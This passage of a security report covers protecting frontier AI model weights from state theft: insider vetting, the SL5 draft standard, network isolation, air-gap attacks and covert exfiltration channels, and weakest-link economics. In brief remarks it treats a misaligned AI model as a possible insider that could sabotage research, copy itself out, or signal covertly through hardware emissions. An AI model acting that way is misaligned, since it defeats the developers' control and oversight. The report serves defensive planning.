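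A reporting channel lets staff pass on concerns that no log would contain. Shaw and Stock found that non-technical employees discovered more of the thefts they studied than technical employees did. In September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive meeting room. It had been there about two days, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer who, they allege, was near the room on several dates although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and son, who left the country in October. No court has yet tested these allegations.

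A channel for raising security concerns helps only if the organization responds to them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that several former employees said the recorder did not surprise them.

Background checks find invented qualifications and undisclosed convictions, but they are poor at finding planted staff, because a state can supply a clean identity. The North Korean operative hired by KnowBe4 passed four video interviews, and the background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. Requiring new staff to collect their laptops in person, with identity documents, would stop much of the North Korean scheme for the price of a trip. Checks at hiring also can't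 find someone who turns later, as Ding did after three years.

Two-person rules stop an insider who acts alone, but not insiders who collude. Ding's colleague scanned his badge for him, apparently as a favour. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that in February 2026 US prosecutors charged a former Google hardware engineer, her sister (a former Google intern) and her husband with conspiring to steal phone-chip secrets. A laboratory can make collusion harder by choosing the second person at random.

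Continuing vetting looks for changes after hiring, such as heavy debts, a second job or unexplained foreign contacts. Some checks are cheap, such as a yearly search for employees' outside business roles. That search might have found Ding in spring 2023, since his start-up had introduced him to investors as its technology chief that April.

Investigators are the expensive part of guarding against insiders, and AI companies are hiring them quickly. Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI has hired 22 this year and Nvidia 16, and most of these jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000. If all 56 people Anthropic has hired since the start of 2024 stayed, paying them $350,000 each would cost about $20 million a year.

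Their work has to include senior executives. Ma reports that Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. Nvidia's board doesn't think company secrets got out, and China denies any espionage. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security officer raises concerns, an executive may be too attached to listen.

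### What government clearances cost, and how they fail

Governments have vetted staff for far longer than companies have. About 4.2 million people were eligible for access to US classified information in 2019. A top-secret investigation costs the government roughly $5,500, and a check for the lower "secret" level a few hundred dollars. In late 2024, even the fastest 90 per cent of top-secret cases took about eight months on average, a long wait for a new researcher.

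Known spies are rare. Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for the US Defense Department counted 209 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2015, about three a year. The count excludes spies who were never caught and people whom vetting deterred.

One of the worst leaks came from Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA) with a top-secret clearance, who gave journalists a large store of secret documents in 2013. A review by the House of Representatives' intelligence committee said he copied 1.5 million documents, beginning in bulk two weeks after a reprimand. The committee said he used his administrator access to search colleagues' drives and tricked some of them into giving him their credentials. Snowden rejects its account. US counterintelligence officials found his 2011 background check incomplete, partly because nobody had followed up a past security violation.

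After the leak, the NSA's director announced a two-person rule for administrators and a 90 per cent cut in their number. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully installed the technology to monitor them.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the chat service Discord from 2022 until his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force inspector general found that his supervisors knew of as many as four suspicious incidents, including his taking notes from intelligence he had no reason to read. Some held back details because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of the supervisors had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended months earlier. Teixeira also worked night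 shifts, when staff were sometimes alone for hours. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and Teixeira got 15 years in prison.

In both cases, initial vetting cleared someone whose later behaviour gave warnings. The failures that mattered most, in these cases and in Ding's, were in monitoring, access control and reporting. These controls cost much less than a government investigation of every employee. A laboratory should therefore have them working before it pays for deep vetting.

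### Five levels for staff in the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues tries to copy the government's security clearance system without government involvement. It gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job comes to the protected models and the systems that guard them.

| Level | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
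| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, acceptance of two-person rules |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for people who look after the weights, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving |

Everybody fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one US clearance applicants use. The organisation rechecks staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, whereas holders of top-secret clearance used to be reinvestigated every five years.

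Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times. SenL-4 researchers need a SenL-5 escort throughout a visit. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so a single room would need about ten SenL-5 staff, plus any needed to escort visitors. At least one SenL-5 employee must also take part in every two-person approval that involves the weights.

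The draft also counts a misaligned or compromised AI model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a kind of insider. It leaves measures specific to that danger to a later version.

Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubt it is enough. A company can ask an applicant about foreign contacts, but it can't check the answer against intelligence files. The draft says organisations may need classified contracts, an arrangement to share information or new legal powers. A classified contract matters because an employer can get someone a US clearance only if that person needs it for government work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect that some personnel measures at the two highest levels may be impossible without government help.

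### Trust, hiring and the law

Vetting produces many false alarms because spies are rare. Suppose two of a laboratory's 2,000 employees are working for a state, and a screening method catches half of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag one spy and about 100 innocent colleagues. The laboratory could investigate everyone flagged, but it would be a serious mistake to treat a flag as evidence of guilt.

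Foreign-born staff are likely to make up many of the 100, since vetting looks for foreign contacts and travel, among other things. They are also a large part of the talent. MacroPolo, a US research group, found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China, slightly more than had first degrees from the US.

The US government's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018, shows how such suspicion can go wrong. In 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee professor, of every charge (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021). The Justice Department ended the initiative the following year. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 61 per cent said they had considered leaving the country. A laboratory that drives such scientists away may lose more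 knowledge to its rivals than a spy would take.

The law also limits how employers can screen and restrict staff. US law forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin, and generally by citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it. Most private employers can't use lie detectors. An employer that buys a background report needs the applicant's written consent, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. California, where most frontier laboratories are based, also bans asking about criminal records before a conditional job offer and voids most agreements not to join a competitor. The SL5 draft's restrictions on departing staff would therefore have to rely mainly on confidentiality.

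Monitoring staff can weaken oversight of the company. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over alleged mishandling of confidential information, which raised questions about independent scrutiny of its models. Whatever the merits of that case, staff who think the security team targets critics will report less to it. A laboratory can reduce the problem by publishing what it monitors and sending safety complaints to someone outside the security team.

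### Where a programme pays

The cheaper controls give a large return against OC3. If each of the 100 people with sensitive access has, for illustration, a 0.1 per cent chance a year of stealing something worth $50 million to the company, the expected loss is about $4.8 million a year. Leaver procedures, monitoring, a reporting channel, basic checks on new hires and a second approver together cost about $1.1 million. If they halve the risk, they return a little over $2 per dollar. The other controls in the cost table cost $3.8 million and could at best prevent the remaining $2.4 million of expected loss, so they wouldn't be worth buying against OC3 alone.

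The calculation changes when the attacker is a state. With the $1 billion loss assumed earlier and one serious attempt a year, the extra $3.8 million pays for itself if it lowers the state's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. Nobody has measured whether deep vetting does that, and a state can supply false identities or threaten employees' relatives abroad, out of the laboratory's sight.

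Two-person rules and reporting have a clearer effect, because they work even when vetting has failed. Suppose a state approaches 20 of the 100 employees and each has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing. It has a 64 per cent chance of recruiting at least one, but only a 26 per cent chance of recruiting the two or more it would need to get around a two-person rule. If each employee approached has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the laboratory has a 33 per cent chance of hearing about the campaign. If training and a trusted security team raise each employee's chance of reporting to 10 per cent, the laboratory's chance rises to 88 per cent.

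## Deciding whether to isolate

Removing the network connection makes it much harder for a hacker abroad to reach the weights, and for an employee who has agreed to help a state to get them out of the building. The main argument for isolating the most valuable models is RAND's (2024) conclusion that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The main argument against it is the cost, most of which comes from slowing down the people who work on those models.

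### What each degree of isolation closes

At SL4, RAND recommends keeping the machines that hold the weights on a separate network, with its own cables, switches and accounts, that connects to the rest of the company at only a few controlled points. Each connection point should be a simple piece of hardware that passes on requests and answers but can't run any other program, so an intruder can't install one there.

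A data diode is a link that carries data in one direction only. In a common design, one end has a light source and the other has only a light sensor, so no software flaw or stolen password can make data flow backwards. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, describe an AI terminal that runs its model locally and receives data over a one-way link, with no return path to any outside network. (They have filed for a patent on parts of the design.)

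A diode's protection depends on which way it points. With an inward diode, a laboratory can bring in software and training data, and an intruder can't send the weights back along the same link, but malicious code can still arrive with the data. With an outward diode, the laboratory can send activity logs to a separate network where an intruder can't edit them, as RAND suggests at SL4. Nobody can send commands in through that link, although an intruder could hide stolen data among the logs. A service that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so its outgoing link needs a limit on how much data it can carry.

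An air gap removes every network connection between a system and the outside, so people carry data across on disks. A SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility) is a room or building that meets US government rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence. It has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, soundproofing, alarms and controlled doors, and visitors leave their phones outside. Many SCIFs also have shielding, because electronic equipment leaks faint radio and electrical signals that a nearby spy can sometimes read. The US government calls both this kind of spying and the defences against it TEMPEST.

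| Degree of isolation | Routes it closes | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Attacks that spread directly from an ordinary office computer | Flaws in the connection points, stolen administrator accounts |
| One-way link inwards | Theft over that link | Malicious code in incoming data |
| One-way link outwards | Commands and malware sent over that link | Stolen data mixed with legitimate traffic |
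| Air gap | Remote access over any network | USB drives, tampered equipment, insiders, accidental connections |
| SCIF around an air gap | Eavesdropping, leaked signals, intruders on foot | Insiders, approved disks, equipment that arrives already tampered with |

Guidance for ordinary AI data centres is much less strict. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* reports that a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, lists "sometimes physical air-gapping" among its measures to keep training data untainted and legally compliant.

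### The SL5 draft's two layers of network

The draft SL5 standard of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, puts one isolated network inside another. The outer network, called the SL5 network, has no connection to the outside world and covers model development, training and the company's own use of its models. It can span several buildings, such as an office in San Francisco and a distant data centre, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

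The inner networks, called weight enclaves, contain only the systems that have to read the weights to train, run, fine-tune or study the model. Each enclave is in a single building and has no direct network link to any other enclave. It runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place in confined environments on the outer network.

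Data above an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted disks, so a laboratory could still move a finished model between buildings but would struggle to train one model in two places. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange of updates a day by disk. They leave open whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance link against a state, even with two encryption devices.

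The building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US standard for SCIFs:

- Windows are banned unless safety codes require them, and so are wireless devices, cameras and microphones.
- Each entrance has two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.
- Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or 15 minutes if it is in approved containers.
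- Cabinets around the servers that process the weights must weaken leaked signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power ten-billion-fold. One reason is that an advanced AI model might be able to send covert messages through its own hardware's emissions.

A laboratory that fears only the theft of weights and keys can follow fewer of the ICD 705 rules than one that also fears sabotage or the loss of its research ideas. The draft also lets the company's chief security officer approve the building, whereas a real SCIF needs approval from a government official. This avoids a long wait, but nobody outside the company checks the work.

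Incoming data is the weakest point. The draft requires the laboratory to hold all outside data in a physically separate area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing anything it flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's best screening is insufficient against a sophisticated attacker, and training a model takes an enormous amount of outside data.

### A data centre that only runs finished models

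RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) avoids much of that problem by leaving out training. It presents a design for a facility that runs finished models and is meant to protect them at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes. It also uses formal methods to prove mathematically that critical components meet their specifications. Each component has only the features its job requires, which leaves less to prove and attack.

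RAND says the design's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule it out for most purposes, but recommends such data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, show what decisions like these involve. Comer works at RAND, and their slides from March describe a project to protect an AI data centre against a state:

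| Question | Their decision | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, for work that can tolerate delays | Instant answers at any hour |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Frequent updates and live web access |
| Design | Custom-built for one purpose | The freedom to use the building for something else |
| Material coming in | Restricted | Quick repairs and upgrades |
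| People on site | As few as possible | Hands-on work with the machines |

Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre gains little. A flaw in software that doesn't change may remain for a long time, but an attacker has few chances to use it when there is no network connection and almost nobody on site.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but it says developers can build this data centre today with proven technologies. Both can be true because the new design leaves out most of what made SL5 so difficult, such as training and a general online service. It is still a design, and RAND recommends that interested organisations begin detailed planning and prototypes.

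### How attackers have crossed air gaps

In 2008 an infected USB drive put a worm called agent.btz on a US military laptop in the Middle East. The worm spread through classified and unclassified networks, and the Pentagon took about 14 months to remove it. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later wrote that it had given a foreign intelligence agency a "digital beachhead" from which data could pass to servers under foreign control.

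Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, spread partly on USB drives and exploited four zero-days in Windows. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had carried an early version into the plant. If so, the operation needed a person inside the plant as well as some of the best malware of its time.

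In October 2024 the security company ESET described a group it calls GoldenJackal, which had built tools for stealing files from isolated computers. The group used them against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and later against a government organisation in an EU country. Staff moved USB drives between connected and isolated machines, and the drives carried the group's code in and stolen files out.

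RAND cites an ESET review of 17 sets of malware that attackers built over 15 years to target isolated networks. All 17 used USB drives, and ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Almost half exploited a software flaw to run automatically when someone plugged in the drive. Almost half could receive commands and send back results, and many operated for years before anyone noticed them.

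The review shows that air gaps fail where USB drives cross them, but it can't show how often, because it covers only discovered attacks and leaves out the networks that stayed secure. A network with no cable to the outside is still connected if people regularly carry USB drives in and out, though data moves more slowly. The SL5 draft relies on disks for its largest transfers, so its protection depends heavily on how the laboratory controls those disks.

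Networks meant to be isolated are sometimes connected by accident. Many secret and top-secret networks run automated tests to check whether they can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended connections turned up about 300 times a year. That is one person's figure, and it is unclear how many networks it covers, but it suggests that an air gap needs constant testing. RAND recommends that a laboratory at SL4 place software next to the weights to keep trying to contact the outside.

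RAND warns that attackers may also disrupt an important service in the hope that hurried staff will plug a debugging device into the isolated system. At SL5, it therefore wants a rule against ever making such a connection, even while the system is down.

### Why code gets in more easily than weights get out

An air gap protects better against theft of a model than against sabotage. A saboteur only has to get code in, and the code can be small. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte, and it did its damage without sending anything out of the plant. The laboratory has to bring in software, data and replacement parts, and any of these can carry that much hidden code. A thief who gets code in still has to get the model out, and a 2-terabyte model compressed 16-fold is still 125 gigabytes, about 250,000 times the size of Stuxnet.

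Researchers have found many ways to send data out of an isolated computer without a cable or a disk. RAND mentions malware that transmits through a computer's speaker in ultrasound, through radio signals from a disk cable, and through memory circuits that imitate Wi-Fi. Much of this work comes from Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, who also sent data by blinking a hard drive's activity light. The table gives the approximate speed of one published attack of each kind. A team at Korea University reported the ultrasound speed, and Guri's team reported the other three:

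| Method | Bits per second | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from a disk cable | 1 | 4 minutes | 32,000 years |
| Ultrasound from a speaker | 20 | 13 seconds | 1,600 years |
| Wi-Fi signal from memory | 100 | 3 seconds | 320 years |
| Hard drive light | 4,000 | Under a tenth of a second | 8 years |

All four need malware already on the machine and a receiver nearby, and the light needs a clear line of sight. An attacker who controlled hundreds of servers could in principle add their speeds together, though signals in one room would interfere with each other. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought stealing full weights this way was infeasible. But a key takes only seconds to send and could unlock an encrypted copy that the thief already has. Shielding therefore mainly protects keys, passwords and other small secrets, and soundproofing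 protects conversations.

The obvious way to steal weights from an isolated network is to carry them out on a drive, since a 2-terabyte drive is smaller than a phone. RAND's SL5 rules require several people to approve anything that leaves the network, and they limit the media used to at most 1/100 of the size of the full weights. For a 2-terabyte model, that limit is 20 gigabytes per device, so a thief would need 100 devices for a full copy but only seven for a copy compressed 16-fold.

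RAND also recommends capping the total data leaving the network at 50 gigabytes a month. A thief using the whole allowance would need 40 months to take a full copy, ten for a four-bit copy and two and a half for a copy compressed 16-fold. RAND set the cap two years before researchers demonstrated 16-fold compression, so a laboratory setting one now should probably choose a lower number. Searching people at the door costs much less than shielding the walls and does more to stop this kind of theft.

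### What isolation costs

Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the cost of a SCIF, a type of secure office, at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 for larger ones and often more than $1,000 for small or complicated ones. Everyone who works on the construction must be a US citizen, and some need security clearances, which limits the choice of builders. Government approval usually takes 6 to 18 months on top of planning and construction.

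The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives the clearest comparison with ordinary offices. It starts from the price of a normal office and adds a percentage for each feature. The second row below is the guide's own example, a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the United States. The last two rows apply its percentages to the same building.

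| Building | Extra construction | Extra security labour | Total per square foot | Multiple of an ordinary office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office | – | – | $252 | 1 |
| SCIF, low or medium threat, no shielding | 80% | 90% | $681 | 2.7 |
| SCIF, low or medium threat, shielding | 150% | 100% | $883 | 3.5 |
| SCIF, highest threat, shielding | 150% | 140% | $984 | 3.9 |

The security labour is mostly for supervising the construction, since a spy's best chance to hide a microphone is before the walls go up. It can cost about as much as the extra building work. The guide expired in 2014 and building prices have changed a lot, so the multiples are more useful than the dollar amounts. (Today's quoted prices look low beside the 2012 totals, probably because they often cover fitting out rooms in an existing building.)

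There appears to be no public estimate of the cost of building an AI data centre to SCIF standards. As a rough guide, a 500,000-square-foot building at $500 to $1,000 per square foot would cost $250 million to $500 million. If it held $10 billion of chips, the secure building would add at most 5 per cent to the cost of the chips. The real figure could be much higher, because a data centre needs large cooling pipes and power cables, and each one that passes through a shielded wall needs its own protection.

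Government cloud contracts give a sense of scale but don't separate out the cost of isolation. The CIA's 2013 cloud contract with Amazon was reportedly worth up to $600 million over ten years. In 2024 Australia said it would spend at least A$2 billion on a top-secret cloud from Amazon. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, within the range analysts quote for commercial AI data centres, but the total includes facilities for less sensitive work.

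There also seems to be no published ratio for how much cheaper it is to build protection in than to add it later, but all the evidence suggests that it is cheaper. New US rules in March 2025 tightened the requirements for radio shielding, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* describes an expensive and comprehensive upgrade for many existing SCIFs. Thiergart and colleagues say that a laboratory can't add these protections at short notice. Retrofitting a working data centre could cost more in idle chips than in construction. Chips worth $10 billion that last five years lose about $5.5 million in value a day, so closing the building for 90 days would waste about $490 million.

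Running costs matter more than construction for the research staff. These illustrative figures are for a laboratory that moves its 400 researchers onto an isolated network:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Secure offices | 40,000 square feet at $500 to $1,000, spread over ten years | $2 million to $4 million |
| Guards | Two posts staffed day and night by ten guards at $100,000 each | $1 million |
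| Duplicated equipment | A second $3,000 computer for each researcher every three years; 5 per cent of $200 million of computing idle because isolated machines can't share spare capacity | $10.4 million |
| Slower research | A tenth of the researchers' time at $150 an hour | $10.6 million |
| Total | | $24 million to $26 million |

With the $1 billion loss assumed earlier and one serious attempt a year, isolation on these terms pays for itself if it lowers a state's chance of success by at least about 2.5 percentage points. A well-run air gap would very likely achieve that, given what a state can do to a connected network.

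The estimate leaves out delay, which could cost more than everything else combined. If isolation causes a one-month delay to a model that would earn $3 billion a year, the company loses $250 million in sales, ten times the total in the table. Safety research would slow down too, since much of it consists of experiments on the newest models.

The benefit of isolation also depends on where the other copies of the model are. Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance of stealing the research copy, and isolation cuts that to 5 per cent. If there are no other copies, the risk falls by 15 percentage points. If the company also sells the model through several cloud providers, and the state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing one of those copies, the total risk falls only from 60 per cent to 52.5 per cent. Isolation is therefore worth most for a model the company uses only internally, or in the months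 before a release.

### Why the experts disagree about the top levels

RAND's experts disagreed about how much of this is necessary. Some were content to stop at SL3, while others doubted that anything would hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, and the experts' estimates of their benefits and costs varied widely.

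RAND reports these positions only briefly, but the evidence suggests reasons for each. One reason to stop at SL3 is that many state intrusions use stolen passwords and old software flaws. Model weights are also so large that narrow interfaces and limits on output already make them hard to steal. Heavy restrictions tempt staff to find workarounds, which can create new vulnerabilities. And if security causes a laboratory to fall behind its rivals, its weights may no longer be worth stealing.

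Pessimists can point to Natanz, where Stuxnet got in despite an air gap and heavy guarding. US intelligence agencies have lost some of their own hacking tools despite cleared staff and decades of practice. An OC5 operation has 1,000 people and years to look for a method the defenders have never heard of, and it can start by targeting suppliers or staff.

Much of the disagreement is probably about whether layers of defence fail independently. RAND recommends two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. The table assumes that a state can defeat any single layer half the time, and the last column adds a 5 per cent chance that one event, such as the recruitment of a security chief, defeats every layer at once.

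| Layers | Chance of success if layers fail separately | With a 5% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 29% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6% | 11% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 5% |

If each layer is much stronger than this, there is little need for more than two. A state that could defeat each layer only one time in 20 would have a 0.25 per cent chance of defeating two. But if a shared failure is likely, say 50 per cent, even eight layers do little against OC5, because half of such operations would succeed whatever the laboratory built. Nobody has measured either number, and a laboratory can't settle the matter by testing, because no red team may bribe its staff or tamper with its chips.

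The pessimists' case is a weaker argument against isolation than it first appears. Even the most capable states carry out only a handful of OC5 operations, so a control that forces a state to use one makes the theft take far more resources. The operation against Natanz took years of work and, if the Dutch report is right, a recruited engineer. Most states couldn't mount a similar operation.

A laboratory can also isolate in stages. It can choose a suitable site, build the walls and shielding, and write its rules for disks while its researchers keep working on a connected network. Those steps have the longest lead times and barely slow anyone down. The main drawback, lost research time, starts only when the laboratory moves a model inside.

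## Deciding where the next dollar goes

Few laboratories can pay for hardware keys, vetting, a cap on outbound data and an isolated building in the same year, so the order of purchase matters. An attacker who can choose a route will take the easiest one, and money spent defending the others adds almost no protection until the laboratory has secured that one. Security people call this the weakest-link rule.

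### The cheapest way in

Suppose a thief has three routes to a model's weights:

| Route | Cost to the thief |
|---|---|
| Break in through software | $5 million |
| Recruit an insider | $1 million |
| Find a forgotten copy on a test server | $50,000 |

The theft costs $50,000 through a forgotten copy, $1 million through a recruited insider and $5 million through a software break-in. If the laboratory hardens its systems until the break-in costs $50 million, the thief can still use the forgotten copy for $50,000. Deleting that copy raises the cost of the theft to $1 million, because the thief would then recruit an insider. The hardening starts to matter only if an insider programme raises the cost of recruiting someone above $5 million.

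In RAND's terms, a $50,000 route is beyond an OC2 budget but easily within an OC3 one. The laboratory has to push every route above $1 million to price out OC3, and above $10 million to price out OC4. (A state that already owns the tools pays less than these prices.)

Most routes have several steps, and the thief has to pay for all of them, so a control on a step that many routes share makes all of those routes more expensive. Anyone stealing weights over the network has to send out terabytes of data. A cap on outbound data that adds $2 million to that step raises the cost of the software route to $7 million and, if it covers the test server, the cost of the forgotten copy to just over $2 million. The cap doesn't affect an insider who carries out a disk, so that becomes the cheapest route, at $1 million.

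The rule is weaker when attackers don't know which route is cheapest. Stealing the forgotten copy costs $50,000 only if the thief can find it. A thief who picked among the three routes at random would choose software a third of the time, and hardening the software would help in those cases. Relying on attackers' ignorance is getting riskier, since AI tools make searching easier.

Detection also raises the price of an attack. If monitoring stops 19 out of 20 attempts on the test server and each attempt costs $50,000, a thief needs 20 attempts on average and pays $1 million, the same as for the insider. In practice, the first alarm should lead the security team to the copy, which they can delete.

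### Two models of the weakest link

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out what happens when several people share a defence and each decides how much effort to make. Each person's payoff is:

> chance that the system holds × value to that person − cost per unit of effort × effort

The chance that the system doesn't fail can depend on the sum of everyone's effort, the greatest individual effort, or the least. Varian compares the last case to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

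When security depends on the least careful person, nobody gains by doing more than that person, because the extra effort costs money without improving security. Everyone's effort therefore settles at or below the level that suits the person with the least to gain relative to the cost. If a laboratory, a cloud company and a small contractor all hold the weights, the contractor probably sets the level of protection. Adding people makes such a system less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is expensive, but it makes a system more reliable when security depends on everyone's combined effort.

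Varian also finds that legal liability for any failure doesn't generally produce the right level of effort in the weakest-link case, but a minimum standard of care does, if those who fall below it have to pay. Anthropic's requirement that partners match its own controls is such a standard.

Varian then adds an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. The result depends on each side's cost of effort divided by what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the defender spends just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to spend to the limit and the attacker still keeps attacking. The first case probably describes a gang that could make $500,000 from a stolen model, and the second may well describe a state that values the model in billions. The result is all-or-nothing partly because Varian assumes that every unit of effort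 costs the same, which is rarely true of security.

In Böhme and Moore's (2010) iterated weakest link model, a single defender faces many threats over many rounds. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and, in each round, takes the cheapest open route if the attack would be profitable. The defender sees which route the attacker used and can close it before the next round.

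Their example has 25 threats and an asset worth $1 million. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. The table gives the defender's best strategy at four levels of uncertainty about those costs:

| Uncertainty | Only one chance to buy: defences bought | Rounds with an attack | Can buy more later: defences bought at the start | Rounds with an attack |
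|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the defender closes 11 routes and leaves the twelfth open, because using it would cost the attacker $26,000, more than there is to gain (if the attacker gains what the defender loses). With a little uncertainty, a defender who can buy more later starts with 9 defences instead of 12. That defender suffers more attacks but earns a 52.8 per cent return on security spending instead of 31.2 per cent, because it learns from each attack which route really is cheap. Under high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to buy buys no defences. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of a sensible strategy. They also note that large upfront costs can justify more protection at the start, and that the model ignores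 harm to outsiders.

The strategy of learning from attacks suits a laboratory's losses to ordinary criminals, such as fraud or hijacked email accounts, but not the theft of model weights. Each attack in the example costs 2.5 per cent of the asset's value, so the defender has enough left to apply the lesson, whereas the first theft of a model can take most of its value. The defender also has to notice an attack to learn from it, and a spy may leave no trace. A laboratory can get some of the same information by paying a red team to look for the cheapest way in and by studying break-ins at other companies.

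### What attackers did when a route closed

Payment cards provide some of the best figures on attacker substitution. Chip cards are difficult to counterfeit, but the chip offers no protection when a customer types the card number into a website. When British banks introduced chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, while fraud at foreign cash machines and in remote purchases rose. According to Böhme and Moore, the banks had not foreseen how quickly fraudsters would switch.

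The United States switched later. Gerdes, Greene and Liu, in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, used the Federal Reserve's survey of card networks to compare two years:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card spending that used the chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Fraud per $100 of card spending | 13.55 cents | 13.46 cents |

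In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion and remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. Criminals switching from in-person to remote fraud can't easily explain the whole rise, since it was bigger than the fall, and online shopping was growing anyway. American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* reports that the card networks deny that chips caused the jump in online fraud. The head of a merchants' group disagreed, saying that fraud had risen partly with online sales but also because remote payments were the "low-hanging fruit".

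Criminals also looked for ways around the chip in shops. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found that counterfeit fraud on debit card networks such as Visa and Mastercard barely changed, from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 9.1 cents in 2021. One likely reason is that criminals made fake cards with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the shop's terminal read the old magnetic stripe instead. Fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled on those networks, from 1.6 to 4.5 cents, probably because they didn't require a PIN. On networks that traditionally require one, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 to 1.7 cents. An account protected by a hardware key has the same weakness as a chip card with a magnetic stripe if it still accepts text codes, because an attacker can use the less secure method.

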